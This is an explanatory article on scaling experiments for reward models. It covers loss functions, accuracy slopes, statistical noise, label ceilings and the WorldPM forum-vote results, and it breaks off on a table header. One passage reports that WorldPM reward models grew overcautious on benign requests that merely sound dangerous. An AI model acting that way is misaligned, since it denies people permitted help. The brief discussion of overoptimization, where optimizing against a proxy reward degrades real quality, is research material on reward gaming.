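# Scaling experiments for reward models: measuring and predicting the effect of data, model size and compute

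## What a reward model is and what a scaling experiment varies

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. A higher score should mean that people would like the response better. Developers train reward models on human choices between pairs of responses. They then use the reward model either to pick the highest-scoring of several responses from another language model or to train that model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

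In a scaling experiment, researchers train many reward models that differ in size or in the number of training examples, and record how performance changes. Human labels and large training runs are expensive, so it is useful to estimate how much more data or a larger model would improve performance before paying for either. A curve fitted to cheaper runs can provide that estimate, provided that it also holds for the expensive ones.

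### Learning a score from choices

Each training example is a *comparison*: a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response the judge preferred. Comparisons suit human judges because a rater may be sure which of two answers is better but unable to say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

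The network starts as an ordinary language model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a model that could already summarise Reddit posts and added a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs one number. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the layout that is now typical, in which a linear layer replaces the model's last layer and turns the internal state at the final token (the last word or word fragment) into the score.

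The labels are choices and the outputs are numbers, so training needs a rule that connects them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r1 and r2, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r1 − r2))).

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training then minimises the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

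loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected),

with natural logarithms. Suppose the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other. The reward model has given the actual label a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the preferred response scored 1 point lower, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing by coin toss.

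During training, each comparison corrects the weights in proportion to one minus the probability that the model assigns to its label. For a pair whose scores differ by 1 point, this factor is 0.27 if the order is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. Pairs that the model already scores in the right order by a wide margin have little further effect.

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, so a raw score has no absolute meaning and researchers have to choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset.

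Some newer systems don't produce a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies language models that read both responses and write a verdict, "A" or "B", sometimes after some reasoning. We can measure how often these verdicts are right, but there is no score gap to put into the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Accuracy and test loss

Researchers test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which it did not see in training. *Accuracy* is the share of them in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Test loss* is the average logistic loss over the same comparisons. The two usually move together, but nothing forces them to. Take a test set of only four comparisons and three invented reward models, with a positive gap wherever the preferred response scores higher:

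| Reward model | Score gaps on the four comparisons | Accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | +0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Variant X | +2, +2, −0.2, −0.2 | 50% | 0.46 |
| Variant Y | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −3 | 75% | 1.21 |

Variant X gets the same two pairs right as before, but by a wider margin, so the loss falls and accuracy doesn't change. Variant Y gets one more pair right but has a much worse loss, because one confident mistake alone has a loss of 3.05. Zhao gives a more extreme example of the pattern in Variant X, where the probability of the correct answer can rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while accuracy remains zero. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing from the extra data.

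It isn't obvious how good either number can get when the labels come from people. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model may therefore have little left to learn even when its accuracy on such labels is well below 100%.

### Putting the scores to use

The *policy* is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. The simplest way to improve its output is *best-of-N*, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores each one with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 1, this is the same as sampling from the policy. Increasing N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, without changing the policy's weights.

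Selection of this kind, like reinforcement learning, shifts the distribution of responses away from the original policy. *KL divergence* measures this shift. It is the average, over responses from the new procedure, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new procedure to its probability under the original policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a procedure discards half of the original probability mass and doubles the probability of every remaining response, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. For best-of-N, a short formula gives the KL divergence from N. It grows slowly, reaching about 6 nats at 1,000 samples. A reward model has learned from a limited range of text, so the further the policy moves from the original, the more its responses differ from anything in the training comparisons, and the less reason there is to trust their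 scores.

Checking whether high-scoring responses are actually better requires a judgment other than the reward model's own score. Asking people at every value of N, for every reward model in an experiment, costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a *gold reward model* of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), whose scores defined how good a response was. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller *proxy reward models* of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Each response then has a proxy score and a gold score. Best-of-N or reinforcement learning raises the proxy score, and the gold score measures the effect on quality. *Overoptimization* occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

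This design is now the usual one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. A gold model can judge an unlimited number of samples cheaply, but the experiment cannot reveal how far its scores differ from human opinion. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this gap and do not treat their gold evaluator as a measure of human writing quality. The evaluator, a generative model trained on votes on Reddit stories, agrees with held-out votes 79% of the time. Overoptimization is not an artefact of using a gold model, since Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, after enough optimization, human judges disliked the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

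### The grid

The basic scaling experiment is a grid. One axis lists model sizes and the other lists dataset sizes. The researchers train a reward model for each cell, in the same way each time, and test all of them on the same held-out comparisons or with best-of-N. Reading along the data axis at a fixed size gives a *learning curve*, performance against the number of comparisons. Reading along the other axis gives the effect of size. Four versions show the range:

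| Study | Source of labels | Reward model sizes (parameters) | Training comparisons | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired labellers | 160 million to 13 billion | 8,000 to 64,000 | Accuracy |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | 3 million to 3 billion | Up to 90,000 | Test loss; gold score |
| Wang and colleagues (*WorldPM*) | Votes on the StackExchange forums | 1.5 to 72 billion | Up to 15 million | Test loss |
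| Aouad and colleagues | Gold reward model | 0.6 to 4 billion | 600 to 300,000 | Gold score |

Training models of different sizes in the same way may not isolate the effect of size. For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues used one learning rate (the step size of training) and one batch size for all models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. This keeps the comparison simple, but a learning rate that suits the smallest model may suit the largest one badly, and part of the measured effect of size would then come from tuning. Raychev and colleagues, who compare models from a single family, Qwen3, also note that its members differ in more than their parameter count.

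Compute, the third quantity in most scaling studies, depends on model size and dataset size, so it is not a separate axis of the grid. Each training token passes through the whole network, so training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Doubling both the model and the dataset roughly quadruples training compute.

### The power law

A grid yields a table of losses. To predict cells that nobody has trained, one needs a formula, and the usual candidate comes from research on language models:

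L = E + A·P^(−a) + B·D^(−b).

L is the test loss, P is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of data, which for a reward model is the number of training comparisons. Experimenters fit the other five numbers to the grid.

E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. One source is disagreement among judges. If people split 73 to 27 on a pair, the best possible prediction is 73%, and its average loss is still 0.58. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels contain no such disagreement. An estimate of E from labels like these should not be applied to human labels.

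The term A·P^(−a) is the extra loss due to limited model size. It shrinks as P grows, and the exponent a sets how fast. The term B·D^(−b) is the extra loss due to limited data. With b = 0.3, doubling the number of comparisons cuts the data term by 19%, and halving the term takes about ten times as many comparisons. With any exponent below 1, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in model size or data than the last.

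The two terms in the formula show whether model size or data limits a reward model more. For example, suppose the size term is 0.04 and the data term is 0.12, both with an exponent of 0.3. Doubling the comparisons lowers the loss by about 0.023, while doubling the parameters lowers it by only about 0.008, so this model is limited more by data. After enough further labelling, doubling the parameters would help more, and new comparisons would help little because the network would be too small to use them.

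Zhao also derives the best split of a fixed compute budget C, assuming that P times D equals C. The best P grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)), so the resource whose term shrinks more slowly should grow faster as the budget increases. The assumption fits language modelling, where text is cheap and the main expense is processing it, but it fits human comparisons poorly because each one also takes a labeller's time. That added expense shifts the best split towards bigger models and fewer labels.

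A scaling law summarises a family of runs that share an architecture, a kind of data and a test. It is not a law in the physicist's sense, and Zhao warns that it can break when any of these changes. Some evidence suggests that reward models follow such curves. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports power laws with correlation coefficients near 0.99. However, its models were learning to tell whether two responses came from the same policy, a task with practically unlimited free labels, so the result only indirectly supports the same regularity for models trained on human comparisons.

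### Proxies, pilot runs and the choice to be made

"Proxy" has two meanings in this literature. Gao and colleagues use it for a reward model that stands in for the judge. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) use "proxy model" for a stand-in for a larger model, trained by the same recipe as the larger model but with far less compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at leading AI companies routinely train such models before they settle on the data for a full-scale run. *Pilot run* is a better name for the small run because it leaves "proxy" for the reward model.

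The two substitutions fail in different ways. A proxy reward model can be wrong about which responses are good, and optimising against it further makes the problem worse. With a pilot run, the measurements can be accurate for that run and still mislead researchers about the large one. König and colleagues stress that small runs alone cannot show whether their results carry over to a larger scale, so someone has to train at that scale to check.

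A developer has to decide whether to spend the next part of the budget on more labels, a larger reward model, or more samples per prompt. Labels are a large one-off expense, and the training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeller hours. A larger reward model takes more compute to train and to run on every response it scores. Extra samples need no training, but they have to be generated and scored for each new prompt, so a best-of-1,000 answer requires a thousand responses and a thousand scores. The developer can't make these three choices separately. Aouad and colleagues start from the observation that a reward model trained on few comparisons is more prone to overoptimization, so the number of samples worth drawing depends on the number of labels already collected.

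## How accuracy rises with more comparisons and larger models

Between 2020 and 2022, three teams measured how much more accurate a reward model becomes when the number of comparisons or parameters doubles. All three found that each doubling adds a roughly constant number of percentage points, but their results differed on how many points it adds and on whether data or model size matters more.

### Three early measurements

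Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on their summarisation comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 points, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 1.8. Across their experiments, the number of comparisons doubled only three times, for a total gain of 3.3 points, while model size doubled more than six times, for a total gain of about 11 points.

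A year later, a second OpenAI team found nearly the opposite balance. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found, and paid contractors to choose between pairs of its answers. They trained reward models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on up to about 16,000 comparisons and kept another 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4, with a noisier trend, so going from the smallest model to the largest, almost eight doublings, added only about 3 points. Each comparison took contractors ten minutes on average because they checked the claims in an answer against its references, so another 16,000 would have taken about 2,700 hours.

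Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covered the widest range of sizes. Their crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's language models and picked the better of two replies at each turn. The team trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. Every model saw each comparison once, at a fixed learning rate, so its accuracy partway through training indicated what a smaller dataset would have given. One run per size therefore supplied a whole learning curve. For the comparisons about helpfulness, the team fitted

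accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 72%.

Bai and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but elsewhere in the paper they put log 64 at about 4.2, which is right only for natural logarithms. If the formula uses them too, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point, to accuracy, and doubling the parameters adds about 0.5. With base-10 logarithms, the gains would be about 0.5 and 0.2.

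| Study | Task | Parameters | Comparisons | Points per doubling of comparisons | Points per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 160 million to 13 billion | 8,000 to 64,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with references | 760 million to 175 billion | Up to about 16,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful dialogue | 13 million to 52 billion | Up to about 90,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

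A developer choosing between more data and a larger model would draw very different conclusions from these rows. On the summarisation slopes, doubling the model raises accuracy as much as tripling the dataset. On the *WebGPT* slopes, the model would have to grow about 23-fold to match the gain from doubling the data. Under Bai's formula, it would have to grow a little over fourfold, regardless of the logarithm's base.

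A constant gain per doubling can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy would eventually pass 100%. Long before that, further gains require very large datasets. Taken literally, Bai's formula implies that a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 million comparisons to reach 80% accuracy. That is slightly more than the 15 million forum votes used for *WorldPM*, and about 200 times the data used to fit the formula.

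The formula also failed on a different dataset. When Bai and colleagues trained their models on the summarisation comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, accuracy did not follow a simple trend with size, and there was an abrupt change between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They tentatively suggest a connection with the size of the model that wrote the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues tested almost exactly this range of sizes, so their figure of 1.8 points per doubling may be an average over a sudden jump and more gradual changes on either side.

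### Why the slopes differ

The three experiments differ in almost everything: task, labellers, language models, training procedure. A later experiment held most of this fixed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models of three sizes on both the summarisation data and the helpfulness data. All of them started from T5, a family of language models from Google, which the team pretrained from scratch. For each size and task they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation across those 25 runs:

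| Parameters | Accuracy on summaries | Accuracy on helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by about 1.5 points per doubling of model size on summaries and 0.7 on dialogue. This difference reproduces most of the gap between Stiennon's 1.8 and Bai's 0.5, even though the same team used the same language models for both datasets. That suggests the comparisons themselves are the main cause. It's unclear which property of the comparisons matters, because the datasets also differ in size. The dialogue models had only about 22,000 comparisons, and a larger model may have less to gain from a small dataset.

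Eisenstein and colleagues also trained one reward model from the largest public T5, with about 11 billion parameters. It beat the 3-billion-parameter models by 8.1 points on summaries and 2.3 on dialogue. The large gain on summaries resembles the break that Bai and colleagues saw on the same data. But Eisenstein's team had not pretrained this model themselves, so better pretraining could explain some of the gain.

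The slope for data probably depends on how much data is already in use. Under a power law, each doubling gains less than the one before, and *WebGPT*, with the fewest comparisons, has the steepest slope. If accuracy behaved as test loss does, then with the earlier illustrative exponent of 0.3, two further doublings would cut the gain per doubling from 1.8 points to about 1.2. Bai's models had also trained on a large set of comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training on any crowdworkers' choices, so they plausibly had less to learn from the new labels.

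Tuning affects how much accuracy appears to rise with model size. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for their reward models. Nakano and colleagues put less effort into tuning their two smaller sizes, so the 0.4 in the table is, if anything, too high.

The slopes also assume a fixed number of passes through the data. Stiennon's and Bai's teams made one pass to avoid overfitting, and Nakano's team stopped after one because validation accuracy was best there. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, found that a second pass sometimes helps. In one of their configurations, it raised the benchmark score from 60.0 to 63.5, a larger gain than any of the three early studies got from doubling the data. With a much higher learning rate, the second pass lowered the score from 55.6 to 52.9. Some of the gain from new labels in a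 single-pass learning curve may therefore have been achievable with another pass over the old ones.

### How many test pairs a slope needs

A one-point gain is small compared with the sampling error of an ordinary test set. If a reward model has accuracy a and the test set contains n independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 70% accuracy and 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points, which is more than the gain from doubling Stiennon's data.

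Suppose that a team wants to confirm that 1.1-point gain, and asks for a difference of at least two standard errors. The standard error of the difference must then be no more than 0.55 points. If each of the two models has its own random test set, their variances add, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets out, and

standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n).

Setting this equal to 0.0055 gives n ≈ 14,000 pairs for each model.

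Testing both models on the same pairs greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy, so the standard error depends on the share d that exactly one model gets right. It is close to √(d/n) for n pairs. With d = 10%, about 3,300 pairs are enough. The models would differ on about 330 of them, with the better model right on roughly 183 and the other on 147, so the conclusion rests on a margin of 36 pairs. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, d would be 42% and 14,000 pairs would be needed again. The saving comes from the models' tendency to make mistakes on the same pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls it a free reduction in variance and recommends the paired calculation wherever practicable.

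These numbers are minimums. If the true gain is exactly two standard errors, the measured gain will be smaller than that in half of all repetitions. An 80% chance of measuring a gain of at least two standard errors requires a test set about twice as large.

By this standard, the 5,500 evaluation pairs of Nakano and colleagues are enough to measure their data slope but not the gain from a single step in model size. At 10% disagreement, confirming a gain of 0.4 points takes 25,000 pairs. Their estimate of the effect of size depends instead on the total rise of about 3 points from the smallest model to the largest. This is a good reason to use a wide range of model sizes in a scaling experiment, although with only three sizes it is hard to tell a straight line from a curve.

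Public benchmarks are often smaller still. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, each with several responses to choose among. An accuracy near 70% over that many prompts has a standard error of 1.1 points. The actual score is somewhat noisier, because it is an unweighted average of six domains, and the precise instruction following domain has only 160 prompts. At an accuracy of 40%, that domain's standard error is 3.9 points. A benchmark of this size can separate a good recipe from a bad one, but it can't reliably detect the gain from doubling the data once more.

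### Variation between training runs

A larger test set does not reduce the variation between training runs. The random seed typically sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues found that both affected their results. Eisenstein and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on the two preference datasets.

With a typical standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, the difference between one run with the smaller dataset and one with the larger has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 points. If the true gain is 1.1 points, the model trained on more data will score lower in roughly one such experiment in ten, from run-to-run variation alone. Three runs at each setting bring the standard error down to 0.49 points, which leaves almost no room for error from the test set. Five runs at each setting, tested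 on 6,600 shared pairs, bring the combined standard error from both sources to about 0.54 points. Measuring the gain this precisely therefore takes ten training runs rather than two, and a few thousand more labels.

Malik and colleagues report two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes that score 60.0 and 59.1. Another such pair scores 72.9 and 71.9. With one run per setting, a reader could easily mistake either gap for the effect of a doubling.

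The variation between seeds can be larger outside reward modelling. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model and found that this variation was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in which responses they prefer. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models that disagreed about which response was better despite being trained under identical conditions, though they disagreed less on reasoning problems than elsewhere. Such disagreement raises d, which increases the number of test pairs needed to compare models.

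Many teams train several seeds and keep the best, which biases the reported accuracy upward. Stiennon and colleagues kept the best of between 3 and 10 seeds, judged on a development set. For normally distributed results, the best of 3 runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 is 1.54 above it. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, those leads are about 0.5 and 0.9 points, so up to 0.4 points of the gap between a grid cell with 3 seeds and one with 10 could come from the extra seeds. The true figure would be smaller, because some of the best seed's lead on the development set is luck and disappears on new pairs. Using the same number of seeds in every cell largely removes the problem, and reporting the mean across seeds removes it completely.

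### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels come from people, and some are wrong. Suppose that a reward model picks the truly better response with probability a, and that a share q of the test labels are flipped at random. The model scores a point when it is right and the label is correct, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

measured accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + (1 − 2q)a.

This is linear in a with slope 1 − 2q, so every gain in a shrinks by that factor, whether it comes from more data, a larger model or better tuning.

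When 20% of labels are flipped (q = 0.2), the factor is 0.6. A model with a true accuracy of 70% then has a measured accuracy of 62%, one with 80% has 68%, and a perfect one has 80%. A true gain of 1.1 points appears as 0.66. If two models disagree on 10% of shared pairs, detecting that gain takes about 9,200 pairs instead of 3,300. The rate of disagreement stays the same because flipped labels only change which model is scored as correct.

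The factor 1 − 2q assumes that errors are equally common on all pairs, but people make more mistakes on close calls. The measured slope depends on the error rate on pairs where the better model changes its answer, and those are likely to be close calls too. If so, the slope shrinks more than the average error rate suggests. On pairs where labellers do no better than chance, an improvement does not raise measured accuracy on average.

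One remedy is to test only on labels that are likely to be right. Stiennon's labellers marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. When choosing among reward models, the team kept only validation labels above a confidence threshold at which it expected 80% agreement with the researchers. It kept low-confidence labels in the training data, where they helped, though less than confident ones. A filtered test set contains fewer of the hard pairs, so the slope measured on it describes an easier task.

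### What agreement between people says about the ceiling

Nobody can observe q directly, so teams measure how often two people agree. That rate usually underestimates the highest accuracy a reward model could reach.

If two labellers each err independently on a share q of pairs, they disagree exactly when one errs and the other doesn't, so they agree on a share (1 − q)² + q². With q = 0.2, they agree on 68% of pairs, while a perfect reward model matches 80% of one labeller's labels, because only that labeller's mistakes lower its score. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) works out the disagreement rate for labellers with different error rates.

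The calculation can also be run in reverse to estimate q from agreement. Stiennon's labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons, which implies a q of about 0.17 and a ceiling of about 83% if every pair is equally error-prone. If instead everyone agreed on 44% of the pairs and opinion was evenly split on the other 56%, two labellers would still agree 72% of the time, but the best possible reward model would also score only 72%, because it could only guess on the split pairs. As long as the labellers come from one pool and judge independently, any mixture of easy and hard pairs that produces 72% agreement gives a ceiling between 72% and 83%, so the agreement rate is the lowest value the ceiling can take.

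In Stiennon's data, the ceiling was probably much nearer 83% than 72%, so a reward model that had caught up with a single labeller still had room to improve. For comparisons with enough labels, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If opinion on the hard pairs were evenly split, a majority vote would not have raised agreement. If everyone, researchers included, erred independently on 17% of pairs, agreement should have risen to about 78%, close to the observed figure.

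A looser bound holds even when labellers' error rates differ. Two labellers agree at least as often as they are both right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The average labeller's accuracy is therefore at most the square root of the average agreement, as *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves. For a large pool of labellers with 72% agreement, the bound is 85%, so even a perfect reward model would match their labels at most 85% of the time.

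Some models exceed human agreement. Researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, yet the formula of Bai and colleagues predicts that their largest reward model will agree with crowdworkers' helpfulness labels more than 71% of the time. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, that model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a similar result by Richie and colleagues, whose models reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 67% where humans reached 57%. The paper also warns that a model can beat people by luck on a small sample, because where labels are only 60% certain, a score on 100 examples will fall between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time.

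Label noise doesn't explain the differences between the three early slopes. Nakano's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, almost the same as Stiennon's, so noise would have shrunk both teams' slopes by about the same factor. But Nakano's team measured 0.4 points per doubling of parameters, while Stiennon's measured 1.8. Bai's crowdworkers may have been noisier. If the 63% agreement figure reflects equal error rates on both sides, noise would have multiplied the slope by about 0.5 for Bai and 0.66 for Stiennon. With Bai's level of noise, Stiennon's slope of 1.8 would have been about 1.4, still nearly three times what Bai and colleagues found.

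These calculations treat mistakes as independent, but some are shared. If most labellers are biased towards long summaries, they will agree with one another more often, and a reward model can raise its measured accuracy by learning the same bias. It can then score higher than a model with perfect judgement. Stiennon and colleagues checked for a length bias by having labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When the improved version was also shorter, human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

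## Why the curve depends on the test set and the kind of reward model

Stiennon, Nakano, Bai and their colleagues fitted their slopes on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. Results can be very different on test sets from other sources. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues tracked the loss of the same training runs on 12 outside datasets, and it fell on some, stayed flat on others and rose on a few.

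### Forum votes and twelve test sets

The training comparisons came from votes on the StackExchange question-and-answer forums. For each question, Wang and colleagues drew two answers and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra vote. They trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, in a single pass through the 15 million comparisons.

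They chose StackExchange after a trial with 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% when trained on StackExchange, 77.0% on Reddit and 69.0% on Quora. This 15-point spread, with model size and amount of data fixed, is several times what any of the early teams gained from doubling their comparisons. Which data works best also depends on the test. Training on pairs of answers 11 or more votes apart gave 85.2% on RewardBench, against 79.9% for pairs one or two votes apart. On RM-Bench, another general benchmark, the close pairs did better, with 75.2% against 71.1%.

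The 12 test sets of the main experiment fall into three groups:

| Group | What separates the two responses | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | One reads well but has a factual error, or is off-topic or incomplete | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | One is correct, by a check of code, mathematics, knowledge or instructions | No improvement on any set | Falls weakly on two sets, rises on at least two | Falls on all six |
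| Subjective (3 sets) | People or GPT-4 liked one better | No fall | No fall | No fall |

On the adversarial sets, the loss fell as a power law in the number of comparisons at every model size. On the objective sets, the curve depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check), but its loss rose on harder sets such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy. Still, a team that trained only the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have concluded that reward models can't learn anything about correctness from forum votes, although the 72-billion-parameter model did.

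Reward models trained for mathematics behave similarly. One experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using labels from an automatic check of the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, models of every size improved steadily during training. On Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and MMLU STEM, which require university-level knowledge, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters barely improved however much data they saw, while those with 14 and 32 billion kept improving.

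Larger reward models don't always improve more with training. On a harmlessness test, loss fell during training for the smallest *WorldPM* model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. Wang and colleagues trace this to requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as questions about weapons in a video game. On a separate test of such requests, loss rose late in training, while detection of truly harmful requests improved and then levelled off. The researchers infer that the models had become too cautious.

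At about 12.6 million comparisons, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly, which a smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million comparisons would not have predicted. The gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, spiked briefly at the same time. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had reached a more general representation of preferences. That is possible, but a single drop in one run could also come from the order of the data or from an instability in training. Repeating the run with the comparisons shuffled differently would help to separate these explanations.

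### The flat subjective curves

The subjective labels came from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers, from the trained annotators of the HelpSteer2 dataset, and from GPT-4. More forum data did not lower the loss on labels from any of these sources. The models with 7 and 72 billion parameters gave about the same results, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results were clearly different.

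Wang and colleagues suspect that forum training gradually weakens the model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers, while some of the judges that produced the test labels still prefer them. An improving model would then lose points for style as it gains them for content, and the two effects could cancel out.

To check this, they fitted a correction to each test set. For each pair of responses, let D be the gap between the reward model's scores, and let Z hold the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The corrected gap is

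R = α·D + β·Z,

with α and the weights β chosen to minimise the logistic loss on the test labels. The fit gives every reward model the full benefit of whatever style preference the labels contain, so a model no longer loses points for ignoring style. For the uncorrected comparison, they set β to zero and fitted only α.

Several results support this account. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the longer-preferred pairs then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs rose with the logarithm of the data, so later training mostly taught the model when a shorter answer is better. The loss on HelpSteer2's separate ratings for verbosity and complexity also rose during training. The correction made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena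 and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with both data and model size. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind.

But the corrected losses still did not fall with more data. The HelpSteer2 results are even harder to explain by style, because the curve for its helpfulness labels was also flat and the correction barely changed it. Style, at least as these four features measure it, can explain why the larger model seemed no better, but not why millions of extra comparisons didn't help. Wang and colleagues leave that question open.

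Two other explanations are also weak. The first is that the scores had grown so far apart that confident mistakes hid an improvement, but the fitted α rescales the scores and would have removed most of that effect. The second is that noisy labels had already set a ceiling, but there was still room to improve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 million forum comparisons agreed with 63.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, while a model of the same size trained on 800,000 comparisons from RLHFlow, a general collection of preference data, agreed with 65.5%. The most likely remaining explanation is that forum voters and chatbot users want partly different things, and not only in length and formatting.

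The choice of judge also changes how much data appears to be useful. Wang and colleagues used successive checkpoints of the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy, then scored the picks on Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model acts as judge. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, results on Alpaca Eval were best after 0.6 million comparisons, or 4% of the data, while those on Arena Hard kept improving until 10 million. The checkpoints picked shorter and shorter responses as training went on. Arena Hard's instructions tell the judge to value concise answers, whereas Alpaca Eval's ask only for the best output from a human perspective, and its uncorrected scores correlate strongly with length.

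### Forum training as a starting point

Flat subjective curves did not make the forum data useless for predicting subjective choices. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting either from a *WorldPM* model or from a model without forum training. The *WorldPM* start raised agreement with Chatbot Arena votes in all six combinations of model size and dataset, by between 0.6 and 1.9 points. The table shows average accuracy, after the style correction, on five objective test sets that cover code, mathematics, science, general knowledge and instructions:

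| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion, no forum training | 7 billion, *WorldPM* start | 72 billion, no forum training | 72 billion, *WorldPM* start |
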